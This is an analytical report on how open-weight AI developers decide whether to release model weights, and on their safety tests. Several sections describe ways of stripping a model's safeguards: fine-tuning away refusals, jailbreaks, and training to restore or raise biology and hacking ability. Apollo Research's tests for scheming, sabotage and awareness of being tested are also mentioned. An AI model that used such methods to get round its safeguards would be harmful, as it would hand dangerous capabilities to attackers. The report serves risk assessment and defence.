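L2 may well be the most important level in practice, because a company that wants to publish the world's best open-weight model has to equal or beat the current best in some areas, and these will often include at least one of the four. L3 will probably come up less often for now. DeepSeek V4-Pro was months behind closed models in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, and a model that far behind doesn't reach L3 for cyberattacks.

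At L2, DeepSeek's staff must prioritize safeguards that still work after release. This is sensible but hard to follow, because few such safeguards exist. Removing dangerous material from the training data looks more durable, but the developer has to do that before training, long before anyone knows which level the model will reach.

#### One decision for hosting and another for weights

DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model through its website or API and whether to publish the weights. If the remaining risk of either release is unacceptable, the company won't go ahead with that release. It can postpone the release, substitute another version, or remove the dangerous ability, according to Inc. Russia, and it can still sell access to the model while keeping the weights private.

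This separation is perhaps the best feature of the policy. If DeepSeek made a single decision about the service and the weights, it would have to either withhold a useful service because of risks that arise only from the download, or publish the weights relying on filters that don't come with them.

It also gives DeepSeek a commercial reason to comply. Inc. Russia notes that companies which now run DeepSeek's models themselves could become more dependent on its cloud service. A decision to withhold weights may therefore be partly financial, as with Z.ai's delay in publishing GLM-5.4. But the commercial motive might also make DeepSeek more likely to follow its rule, since companies are more likely to bend rules that would lose them a lot of money.

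DeepSeek hasn't yet withheld any particular model under the policy.

### Opening a model in stages

A release rule can include options between withholding a model's weights and releasing them. Thinking Machines, an American start-up that has published two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, proposes widening access step by step. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company bases the decision on how dangerous the model is and how well prepared the world is for it. It says a developer should choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each point, and reconsider as new evidence arrives.

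The company describes several kinds of access and what each is for:

- **Early use by defenders.** Selected organisations send requests to the hosted model, look for weaknesses in their own systems and repair them. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, which it gave to a small group before any wider release.
- **Fine-tuning by vetted defenders.** They adapt the model to detect or block attacks. The winning team in a US government competition fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. The weights stay on the provider's servers, so the provider can still monitor the work and revoke access.
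- **Access to the internals for vetted safety researchers.** They can find out how easily the refusals come off and how capable the model is without them.
- **Monitored public use.** The developer watches how ordinary users and abusers behave before it gives up control.

The developer may then publish the weights, or it could stop at hosted fine-tuning for years. Hosted fine-tuning would give most customers what they want from open weights, but it wouldn't help those who need to keep their data away from the developer.

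Meta judges a model by how much harm it could enable, and DeepSeek by how it compares with its rivals. Thinking Machines proposes also considering the state of the defences. A model can then become safer to publish without any change to it, because people have repaired the flaws it could exploit. Such repairs are a better reason to relax restrictions than a rival's release, because they reduce the danger.

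Giving defenders early access to a model works best against cyberattacks, because they can repair a lot of important software in a few months. The same head start would do little in biology, where defences take years to build. A strict requirement that defences be ready before release could therefore keep a model with dangerous biological abilities private for a very long time. Thinking Machines doesn't draw this conclusion, but it does hope to keep dangerous knowledge out of models in the first place.

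Developers also have difficulty learning from monitored use, because people who plan serious misuse have good reason to avoid a service that logs their requests. A period of public access with few problems is therefore better evidence that misuse is rare under monitoring than that it would be rare without it. Thinking Machines also warns that the stages have to move quickly, since defenders learn little from practising against an outdated model. A fast schedule leaves even less time to notice problems.

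Thinking Machines calls its proposal "not a complete release standard". It has yet to say what evidence should move a model from one stage to the next, what should halt that progress, or how to measure whether defenders are ready, but it plans to publish more detailed criteria. To decide whether to release Inkling, it mainly compared the model with existing open-weight models. After testing, it concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what those models already posed.

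### The same model under two rules

In an invented example, a test scores models' skill at cyberattacks from 0 to 100. The best open-weight model scores 60 and the best closed model 80. Three developers each have a new model, scoring 55, 65 and 85. Under a comparative rule like DeepSeek's, a model below 60 is L1, a model from 60 up to 80 is L2, and a model at 80 or above is L3. Under a fixed threshold of 70, a developer may publish anything below 70 and must withhold the rest.

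A year later, rivals have improved. The best open-weight model now scores 70 and the best closed model 90. The three new models haven't changed.

| Candidate's score | Comparative rule at first (open 60, closed 80) | Comparative rule a year later (open 70, closed 90) | Fixed threshold of 70, both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | L1: may publish | L1: may publish | May publish |
| 65 | L2: needs analysis and approval | L1: may publish | May publish |
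| 85 | L3: no weights without a margin of safety | L2: needs analysis and approval | Must withhold |

The comparative rule is at first the stricter of the two for the model that scores 65. The fixed threshold lets its developer publish immediately, while the comparative rule requires the developer to stop and justify being ahead of every other open-weight model. Although the comparative rule can be a loophole, it also puts the most scrutiny on whoever is about to release a model more capable than any that people can already download, even if nobody has worked out where to set a fixed threshold.

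A year later the positions have reversed. The model that scores 85 can do as much damage as before, but it has dropped from L3 to L2, so its developer no longer has to show a margin of safety. If someone then publishes a model that scores 90, the model that scores 85 drops to L1.

DeepSeek's red lines provide some protection against this. Suppose its experts put the red line for cyberattacks at 70 on this scale, and no safeguard lowers the risk after release. At L2, the analysis would find that the model scoring 85 is over the line, and the company shouldn't publish it. The red line therefore acts as a fixed threshold within the comparative rule. But the comparison determines whether anyone carries out the analysis, because DeepSeek requires it only at L2 and L3. An L1 model needs only the ordinary assessments. Once a rival has published a model scoring 90, DeepSeek can skip the analysis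 for its own model scoring 85, even though this is the one test that doesn't depend on rivals. DeepSeek also promises not to release any model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, which might still prevent the release if someone checks that risk.

The simplest fix would be to require a red-line analysis for any model above a fixed score, whatever its level. DeepSeek would spend time analysing some models that add little, but it would at least know when it was publishing a model that crossed its own red line.

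Real scores are much messier than these. A comparative rule needs fair measurements of rival models, which are hard to get for closed ones. Refusals can make a closed model look weak, as they did in Mistral's Cybench comparison, and a developer that relied on such figures would set the closed baseline much too low. That error is safe, because it moves more candidates up to L3. Developers who optimise for public benchmarks inflate their models' scores, and an inflated score for the best open-weight model is an unsafe error, because it moves candidates down to L1.

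### How each release raises the baseline

Under a comparative rule, each release that beats the best open-weight model becomes the baseline for the next, so small increases can add up to a large one. In the invented example, the best open-weight model again starts at 60. One company publishes a model that scores 64, arguing that four points add little. A second company then publishes one that scores 68, which is also only four points above the best open-weight model. After five such releases, the best open-weight model scores 80. A jump from 60 to 80 would have alarmed people if one company had proposed it, but no company had to defend it. A fixed threshold of 70 would have allowed the first two releases and stopped the third, at 72.

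Under DeepSeek's rules, an L1 model is by definition weaker than something already public, so only L2 and L3 models can raise the baseline for later comparisons. DeepSeek's committee therefore has a chance to stop each increase that DeepSeek itself would cause, but it has no say over other developers' releases. A developer with no written rule, or a careless one, can publish a much stronger model and lower the requirements for every company that uses a comparative rule. In the long run, the least cautious capable developer sets the standard, and the others can follow without breaking their own policies. Moonshot's stated aim of not extending the frontier of open-weight cyber ability has the same weakness.

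The baseline also rises between releases because outsiders improve the models they have downloaded. A developer that measures its candidate against these improved versions will reach L1 more easily.

Closed laboratories face much the same problem. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

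#### Why a developer might follow anyway

The obvious objection to a fixed threshold is that withholding a model achieves little once an equally capable one is public. If anyone can download a model that scores 90, an attacker has no use for one that scores 85, and the developer withholding it gives up customers, reputation and outside research for almost no benefit. A fixed threshold would require this sacrifice year after year. It would also put cautious developers at a disadvantage, because their users would move to developers without one.

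This argument is hard to fault for a single decision if the two models are equal, but they may differ in ways that a score on one test doesn't capture. A model with the same score could be small enough to run on a laptop, easier to fine-tune, or better in a language that the existing model handles poorly. Thinking Machines considered differences like these for Inkling when it asked whether the model's ability to process images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful skills easier to use.

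The reply also supports only part of DeepSeek's rule. It justifies treating a model leniently when anyone can download a stronger one, but not the drop from L3 to L2 when a *closed* model improves. In the worked example, the 85 model became easier to publish partly because the best closed model went from 80 to 90. Attackers can't download that closed model, so it doesn't make the 85 model redundant. One possible defence is that companies have had time to use the better closed model to find and repair the flaws the 85 model could exploit. This might be true for software, at least in large organisations, but it is not convincing for biological weapons, where a closed model's lead doesn't give the public comparable protection.

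The reply also doesn't cover the first developer to release. The developer of the model that scored 90 couldn't point to an existing equal, and the harm from its decision includes harm from whatever other developers then felt free to publish. If companies expect their rivals to follow, the first release matters more than its own marginal risk suggests. DeepSeek's record of cumulative contribution could account for this, but only if its staff count the later releases that a decision makes easier as well as the earlier ones.

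On balance, a good rule would use both a comparison with public models and a fixed limit. The comparison is a reasonable way to avoid restricting models that add nothing and to identify those that add something. Above the limit, a company wouldn't release a model merely because a rival's came close. The difficult case is a model above the limit when an equivalent is already public. Withholding it would probably do little good by itself. A firm expectation that several companies would withhold such models might make the first release less attractive, but nothing currently supports that expectation.

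### Who checks that companies follow their rules

The companies mostly check themselves. Meta's staff carry out the tests and its managers decide what to do about the results, although Zuckerberg plans to let the company's independent directors approve the safety criteria. The framework doesn't oblige Meta to publish its assessments.

DeepSeek's ethics committee supervises the policy and must approve the release of weights at L2 and above. Liu reports that it has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies. They come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts when it thinks them necessary. The committee therefore includes people whose teams built the model and want to ship it. Including safety and legal staff is better than leaving the decision to the founder alone, but they all ultimately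 work for him. DeepSeek records the margin of safety at L3 internally and has not promised to publish the full record.

DeepSeek does promise to publish a model card, a document describing the model, with every release of a general-purpose model. According to Zhidongxi, the card and any technical report will include a statement that DeepSeek has assessed the model under the policy, the risks covered, a summary of the results, and the reasons for the decision to release. If kept properly, this promise would be a large change for the industry in China. Actualno cites an October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that safety results had been published for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. Many of the 857 were probably small models or minor variants, for which nobody would expect a full assessment. DeepSeek also commissioned an outside organization,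 Concordia AI, to assess a version of V4-Pro, and Concordia published the result on 25 November, about a week before the policy came out.

Thinking Machines gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling, so outsiders have at least tried to find faults. But Thinking Machines chose the testers and made the final release decision itself. Google, Nvidia, Naver, G42 and Cohere likewise apply their own policies.

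Under the policies alone, nobody outside these companies can block a release. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI make its thresholds measurable and enforceable by outsiders, notify the authorities when a model crosses one, and remove its leaders' power to overrule its internal safety advisory group. The same advice would suit most developers of open-weight models, and is arguably more urgent for them because they cannot withdraw a model after releasing its weights, as a closed laboratory can if it is found to have broken its own rule. Liu doubts that companies will keep self-imposed promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

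Comparative rules have an advantage over fixed thresholds expressed in words, because outsiders can check how they were applied. Anyone with enough computing power can download the best open-weight models, run the same tests on them and on a newly published DeepSeek model, and work out whether it belonged in L1. Government institutes and university groups already run such tests. They can't check DeepSeek's margin of safety in the same way, because it depends on estimates and red lines that only the company sees. They can check the level only after the weights are public, so they could catch a misclassification but couldn't undo the release.

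## Developers' tests with safeguards removed

Outsiders can seldom test a model thoroughly until its weights are public, so the decision to release usually depends on the developer's own tests. Developers have often judged a model's danger by counting how many unsafe requests it refuses. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that this tests the model as published, but a determined attacker will retrain it. All five authors worked at OpenAI, which used their results in deciding whether to publish gpt-oss.

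A model's refusals can give a misleading picture of its abilities. One of OpenAI's own tests asks for written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and the company put human experts' score at roughly 20%. The public version of gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained it to comply and gave it more practice in biology, it scored higher than the experts.

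A model may fail a dangerous task because it lacks the skill or because its training makes it refuse. Thinking Machines notes in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* that adversarial fine-tuning can show which is the cause.

### How much protection the testers remove

The easiest safeguards to remove are the filters on the developer's server, which testers can simply switch off. This shows what happens when someone downloads the weights and uses them unmodified. Testers can add jailbreaks to see how easily clever wording gets past the model's refusals. They can also train the model to comply, which removes most of the refusals from the weights. They can then train it in a dangerous subject to estimate what a skilled, well-funded attacker might add.

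Three developers have gone to different lengths:

| Model | What the testers did | Scores published? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Ran it without the service's filters, with and without jailbreaks | Yes |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | Trained it to comply | No |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Trained it to comply and to do better at biology or hacking | Yes |

The further the testers went, the more reassuring a low score is.

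### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues introduced malicious fine-tuning, at least as a test that a large developer runs before a release. They removed the model's refusals, as others had done before, and also tried to raise its dangerous capabilities as high as they could.

OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training methods to approximate the attacker's. They made one version of gpt-oss for biology and another for cyberattacks. They left out self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because they thought gpt-oss was far from a dangerous level in that area.

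OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. In the biology tests they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get from it with jailbreaks. They also compared gpt-oss with three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which they didn't fine-tune.

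#### Biology

The biology version could search the web. It beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, by one point, and did worse on the other three. The test it won used multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. Even after extra training in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, it was worse at this than experts.

The open-weight models were close behind. Fine-tuned gpt-oss was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly ahead of R1-0528 at finding protocol errors. On written answers about biological threats, it was within the margin of error of all three rivals. It had a clear lead on only one test, which OpenAI built from 52 laboratory procedures that scientists had used themselves and that weren't available online. The ordinary gpt-oss also led on that test.

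SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. Fine-tuned gpt-oss averaged about the same as o3 on these, and roughly 3 to 5 points more than R1-0528 with web search. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's comparison.

#### Cyberattacks

The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss on 264 hacking exercises and tested it on harder, professional-level ones. Its score rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and every version did worse than o3. On five simulated networks, every model failed every time unless the testers gave it hints.

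gpt-oss hadn't refused the hacking tests in the first place, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures had little to do with hacking knowledge. It wasted time on slow operations, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. Developers have improved these general skills a great deal since August 2025, so nobody should assume that a 2026 model would do as badly.

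#### How the results supported release

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability to what people could already download, but wouldn't significantly advance it. This claim about marginal risk is fairly solid, because they fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the models they compared it with. Fine-tuning those models too would probably have raised their scores and made gpt-oss look even less exceptional.

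The claim that gpt-oss was below High is weaker. It depends on o3 being below High, and on gpt-oss being no more dangerous than o3. But gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests, and o3 was close to the High threshold. In July 2025, the month before the release, OpenAI had also begun to treat ChatGPT Agent, another closed product, as High in biology. So gpt-oss was probably not far below the threshold.

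OpenAI relied on the study again when it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of fine-tuned models that check text against a safety policy. OpenAI added no biological or cybersecurity data when training them, and decided that the earlier worst-case results still applied. This is reasonable, since the study had estimated what much more hostile training could do, but the estimate will become less reliable over time because later attackers will have better methods.

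### What the outside reviewers could check

Several outside groups reviewed OpenAI's method before the release, and METR (2025) published an account of its review. OpenAI asked only for suggestions that concerned catastrophic risk and that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

METR made 17 suggestions and marked six of them as urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine, although METR's own table adds up to eight. The model card for gpt-oss lists the suggestions OpenAI adopted and those it declined. One suggestion led to more checks on ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can find mistakes in laboratory protocols. An earlier version of the test had made models look better than they were, so OpenAI corrected it and ran all the models again. ProtocolQA was especially important for deciding whether a model was High because o3 had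 already passed the expert level on the other three biology tests.

METR also asked OpenAI for clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them or the reasons for them. Outsiders can therefore read the scores but can't tell which score would have counted as too dangerous.

The review took place under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post. METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions didn't change. METR could still say publicly which of its urgent requests OpenAI hadn't fully met, which is useful.

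### Inkling

Thinking Machines published Inkling's weights on 15 July 2026 but withheld the weights of the smaller Inkling-Small until it had tested it, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The company tested both models itself, gave outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests.

The company's internal tests covered what the models know about hacking and CBRN weapons, and whether they can apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The company also tested a wide range of ordinary misuse, including tasks in which a model uses tools. Another set of tests paired harmful requests with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and sound. The harmless requests were included because a model that refuses everything would look safe if tested only on harmful ones. The results were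 similar to those of other open-weight models.

Of the four outside organisations, FAR.AI tested for dangerous skills in cyberattacks and CBRN. Apollo Research looked for signs that the model would scheme or commit sabotage, and tested whether it could tell when it was being tested. Scale AI tried to get the model to break Thinking Machines' rules, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, for example about suicide and eating disorders. None found abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Those that assessed the model's safeguards did not find them meaningfully weaker than those of existing open-weight models.

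The compliant versions gave no new help with cyberattacks or CBRN tasks either, and Thinking Machines judged them comparable to existing open-weight models. OpenAI trained versions of gpt-oss to be better at these tasks, but Thinking Machines doesn't report doing the same with Inkling. Such training might not have changed the results much, since most of the improvement in OpenAI's biology version came from removing refusals and adding web search. But that finding may not apply to Inkling, which is a different model and is meant to be easy to adapt. Axios reports that the company is focusing on customisation rather than on beating OpenAI on benchmarks.

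A bigger weakness is that Thinking Machines published its conclusion without any scores and without naming the open-weight models it used for comparison. Readers can't tell whether Inkling did slightly or much worse than the best of them. The conclusion is plausible, because the company doesn't claim that Inkling is among the most capable models, but readers can't check it.

### DeepSeek's tests of R1

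DeepSeek's 2025 *Nature* article, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues), reports how often R1 gave unsafe answers with and without the filter on DeepSeek's own service. The filter checks each conversation against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to another model, DeepSeek-V3, which compares the answer with written safety standards. The system can then withdraw the answer.

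The researchers wrote 560 questions in Chinese on 28 topics and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. They combined questions from this set with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232. GPT-4o graded each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and in a sample it agreed with human graders more than 95% of the time.

| Model | Unsafe answers to ordinary questions | Unsafe answers with jailbreaks |
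|---|---|---|
| R1 without DeepSeek's filter | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with the filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 without the filter | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

Guo and colleagues call R1 without the filter "relatively unsafe" on ordinary questions, and say the same of GPT-4o. The jailbreak results are much more worrying. DeepSeek built R1 and V3 from the same base model, but jailbreaks worked more than twice as often on R1 as on V3, so R1's later training probably made it easier to jailbreak.

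The filter on DeepSeek's own service prevented almost all unsafe answers to the jailbreak questions, mostly by blocking responses. With the filter on, R1 refused 87.3% of the questions. Users who download R1 get the model without the filter, which gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of them. Guo and colleagues advise companies that build services on R1 to add a similar filter, but this helps only if the companies choose to do so.

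The scores for other companies' models include whatever controls those companies run themselves, while R1 and V3 are scored both with and without their developer's controls. Comparing Claude's lower figure with R1's score without controls shows what an attacker gains by choosing a downloaded R1 over a hosted Claude, but it doesn't show that Claude's weights would be safer if somebody published them.

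These tests are also weak evidence about severe harm, because they measure how readily R1 produces forbidden content, not how capable it is of helping someone make a weapon. An answer can count as unsafe without teaching an attacker anything useful. The 28 topics include drug-making and cybercrime, but also bullying, cheating in exams and marital infidelity. On HarmBench, a public safety test, R1's score fell from 89.3% with the filter to 35.0% without it, and the researchers attribute its weak performance to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics.

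DeepSeek's researchers warn that R1's reasoning could make a dangerous plan more workable and that users could remove its protections by fine-tuning, but they report no test of a retrained model. DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025, and the published safety comparison includes results collected that April, too late to affect the release. The company may have run earlier tests without publishing them.

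### How common such tests are

tech360.tv quotes one observer, Fang Liang, who thought that recognition from *Nature* might encourage other Chinese companies to be more open about safety. DeepSeek itself didn't keep it up at first. When it released V3.2 in December 2025, the document describing the model mentioned no safety evaluations at all, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. Transformer adds that DeepSeek may have done them and kept the results private. The company's policy of December 2026 does require tests with the service's protections switched off, as Exame reports, which is closer to what it did with R1 than to OpenAI's method.

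Casper and colleagues could cite only one example of a developer testing a model with adversarial fine-tuning, gpt-oss. Inkling is a later example, though it comes without scores, and there may be others. Mistral's refusal rate for Large 4 isn't comparable. Tencent's promised safety report on Hy4 could include tests of a retrained version.

A company that can train a large model can certainly afford to test a version that doesn't refuse requests, since removing refusals is cheap enough for hobbyists to do. The full method needs a lot of computing power and people who understand both biology and AI training, but its cost is a poor reason to leave the test out altogether.

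### What a low score can miss

Tests of a fine-tuned model can show that it is able to complete a dangerous task but not that it is unable to, because a failure may only reflect the testers' limited data, tools and time. Wallace and colleagues say their training data were fairly small and left gaps, such as the lack of newly discovered flaws in real software in the hacking exercises. They also gave the model simple tools, although other researchers had got better results by dividing the work among several AI agents. An attacker might also train the model on the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data.

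Repeated attempts can also make up for a lack of skill. The researchers estimated that if gpt-oss could try each professional hacking exercise 367 times, it would solve 75% of them at least once. Someone searching publicly available code for flaws on their own machine can let the model fail hundreds of times, but that many attempts against a live system would probably alert the defenders.

Thinking Machines lists the maximum risk of a released model as an open research problem. It wants to know how quickly safeguards weaken as an attacker uses more time, data and effort. A single fine-tuning run tests only one budget, so runs at several budgets would be much more informative, especially if scores were still rising when the budget ran out.

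The benchmarks also measure the risk of real harm only indirectly. Most of OpenAI's biology tests ask harmless questions about laboratory work, on the theory that someone making a weapon would need the same skills. A high score doesn't prove that a novice could follow the model's advice with real equipment. The model may also be useful to an attacker despite a low score on one test, if the attacker already has that skill and needs help with something else.

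### Why a comparison can't measure the total risk

Two models with the same test score can add different amounts of risk. gpt-oss-120b has less than a fifth as many weights as DeepSeek R1, so it is much cheaper to run and probably to fine-tune. Wallace and colleagues estimated marginal risk from test scores alone, but they acknowledge that ease of use could matter too.

The comparison also doesn't measure how dangerous the existing models are. OpenAI in August 2025 and Thinking Machines in July 2026 both concluded that their models added little to what people could already download. Open-weight models had improved a great deal in those eleven months, so by 2026 the same conclusion could apply to a much more capable model.

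In their study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues warned about this gradual rise and wrote that developers should also look at absolute risk. They thought even small models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace. A developer that reports only a comparison, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling, gives outsiders no way to see how close its model is to that level.

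## Removing dangerous knowledge during training

A developer that expects people to remove a model's refusals can try to limit how much dangerous knowledge the model learns. *Data filtering* removes material on a dangerous subject from the training data so that the model never learns it. Training a model to refuse leaves the knowledge in its weights, but an attacker with a filtered model has to find the missing material and teach it to the model.

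EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute ran the most detailed public experiment on removing dangerous knowledge during training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch with and without text related to biological weapons, then tried to restore the missing knowledge to the models trained without it.

### How the filtering works

The researchers first had to choose what knowledge to keep out of the models. To avoid working with real weapons instructions, they chose harmless knowledge from related subjects, such as how virologists modify viruses. A model without this knowledge would presumably be of little help in making a weapon. WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test, measures this kind of knowledge.

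They then had to find the relevant documents among hundreds of millions, which they did in two stages:

1. A language model drew up a list of suspicious terms from about 24,000 specialised documents. A simple program searched all the training data for these terms and approved any document with fewer than two of them. More than 90% of documents passed at this point.
2. A small classifier, trained partly on documents that experts had labelled, judged the rest by their content. It could approve a document that mentioned pathogens only in passing.

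The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The researchers also tried the word search alone, which is cruder because it removes many harmless documents. For most of the training of their two main filtered models, they used only the word search, which removed about 8% of the documents. For one of these models, they added the classifier in the last phase, which reduced the share of documents removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%.

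Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The filtered models trained on some documents more than once to reach that total.

Testing whether a model lacks some piece of knowledge is hard because the model can guess. Always choosing the longest answer on WMDP-Bio would score 46%, compared with 25% for guessing randomly among the four options. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version of the test in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

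### How hard it was to put the knowledge back

The researchers then attacked their models with adversarial fine-tuning, training them on 305 million tokens of specialised biology text over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted the attack throughout. The best earlier safeguards had failed after less than a tenth as much training.

One of those earlier safeguards is circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing when a dangerous subject comes up. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid it, so a company could accidentally remove it while adapting a model to its own work. Fine-tuning on the same articles didn't improve the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology.

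But 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. The attack took 17 hours on two Nvidia processors, which would probably cost around a hundred dollars to rent, and an attacker could easily train for longer. The researchers think good training material would be harder to get than computing power. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. An attacker would probably spend less, since they wouldn't need to write a test. The attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss also had a computing budget in the millions. Filtering is therefore likely to work better against a lone amateur than against a well-funded group with its own biologists.

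The researchers also tried replacing the specialised documents in the training data with versions that Claude had rewritten to contain errors. This worked no better than leaving the documents out, and it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous subjects. The researchers suspect that the fake documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess well.

### When somebody supplies the missing information

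A filtered model can still use dangerous information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert to answer alone but easy with the summary of a particular scientific paper. The filtered models did well when given the summary.

Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the summary, and combining it with filtering worked best overall across the attacks. But every combination of safeguards failed when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the summary.

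This is a serious limit for current models, which can search the web and read what they find, as the biology version of gpt-oss did. The researchers reply that somebody who can find a paper with a search tool could read it themselves, so the model adds little. I expect this is true for an expert, but a novice may not know which paper to look for or how to apply it, and a capable model could help with both.

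The same weakness means that filtering hinders legitimate scientists less, because they can give the model the papers they need. On a hosted service, a developer could connect a filtered model to a library of sensitive research and open the library only to people it trusts.

### Whether the results apply to larger models

The *Deep Ignorance* models are small and deliberately basic. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights. A larger model can learn more from fewer examples, so the few documents a filter misses might matter more. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists this as an unanswered question. The web also contains dangerous material in far more languages than most filters cover.

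That review, published in March 2026, found mixed results elsewhere. Other researchers have also reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology by filtering. But OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found that the filtering didn't work. Filtering also seems to fail for narrow scientific topics. Developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how they chose it, so it is hard to tell why some attempts succeed.

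Filtering toxic text out of training data doesn't reliably make a model safer, and sometimes makes it easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because rudeness, or willingness to help with a crime, doesn't depend on precise facts. A model can pick up such tendencies from almost anywhere in that data, but it can learn a laboratory technique only from the relatively few documents that describe it.

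Anthropic and AE Studio have worked on *modular training*, an alternative to leaving dangerous material out of the training data. It generally means keeping different kinds of knowledge in separate parts of a model. A developer could then publish the weights without the part that holds dangerous biology, and offer the complete model to vetted scientists on its own servers. This would be cheaper than training two models, but it would work only if little of the dangerous knowledge had spread to the published part and fine-tuning couldn't quickly restore what was removed. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* would be a reasonable way to check both conditions.

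### Why cyberattack is harder to filter than biology

Thinking Machines argues that much of biology consists of specific findings, such as which reagents and conditions a procedure needs. Somebody had to do an experiment to discover them, and a model usually learns them from particular documents. Removing those documents from the training data should leave the rest of the model's knowledge mostly intact.

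Hacking depends much more on general skill. People find security flaws by reading code closely and working out how a program handles unexpected input, much as programmers do to fix ordinary bugs. A developer can remove every hacking manual from the training data and still produce a model that hacks well by training it to program very well. General training in programming and tool use would probably have fixed most of gpt-oss's failures at hacking exercises, such as mishandling its tools, but a hacking manual wouldn't have.

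Defenders need to exploit flaws too, so a filter strict enough to stop attackers would also make the model less useful for security work.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Before launching Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot found hacking material in two stages of training and removed it, while keeping the general programming work, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. One stage was mid-training, a late stage in which developers concentrate on specialised and high-quality text. The other was reinforcement learning, where some of the practice tasks involved looking for security flaws.

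Both stages come after the model has read most of its training text. Unless Moonshot also filtered that earlier text, K3.1 Pro probably kept whatever it had learned about hacking from it. *Deep Ignorance* filtered from the beginning, so its results may not apply to K3.1 Pro.

On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% and a similar version trained without the precautions scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express. This kind of comparison is a good way to measure a filter's effect, and few developers have published anything like it, but nobody outside the company had verified the results.

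The filter lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points, which doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19.0%. On 200 tasks, the unfiltered version would fail 19 and K3.1 Pro would fail 38. An attacker would care more about the 162 tasks that K3.1 Pro still completes than about the doubled failure rate. Repeated attempts would probably succeed on some of the tasks lost to the filter.

The test may also have been too easy to show the filter's full effect. A model already scores 90.5% on it, so it can contain few harder tasks, and the filter could have made a larger or smaller difference on those.

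K3.1 Pro remained strong at programming. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives Moonshot's own score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. This suggests the filter did not greatly harm ordinary ability, though a score for the unfiltered version on the same test would be better evidence.

#### What Moonshot means by the frontier

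Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". K3.1 Pro seems to meet this aim if the frontier includes closed models, since ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) reports the company's claim that the model is worse at finding flaws than other advanced models. But a model could meet that standard and still be better at hacking than any other model available to download.

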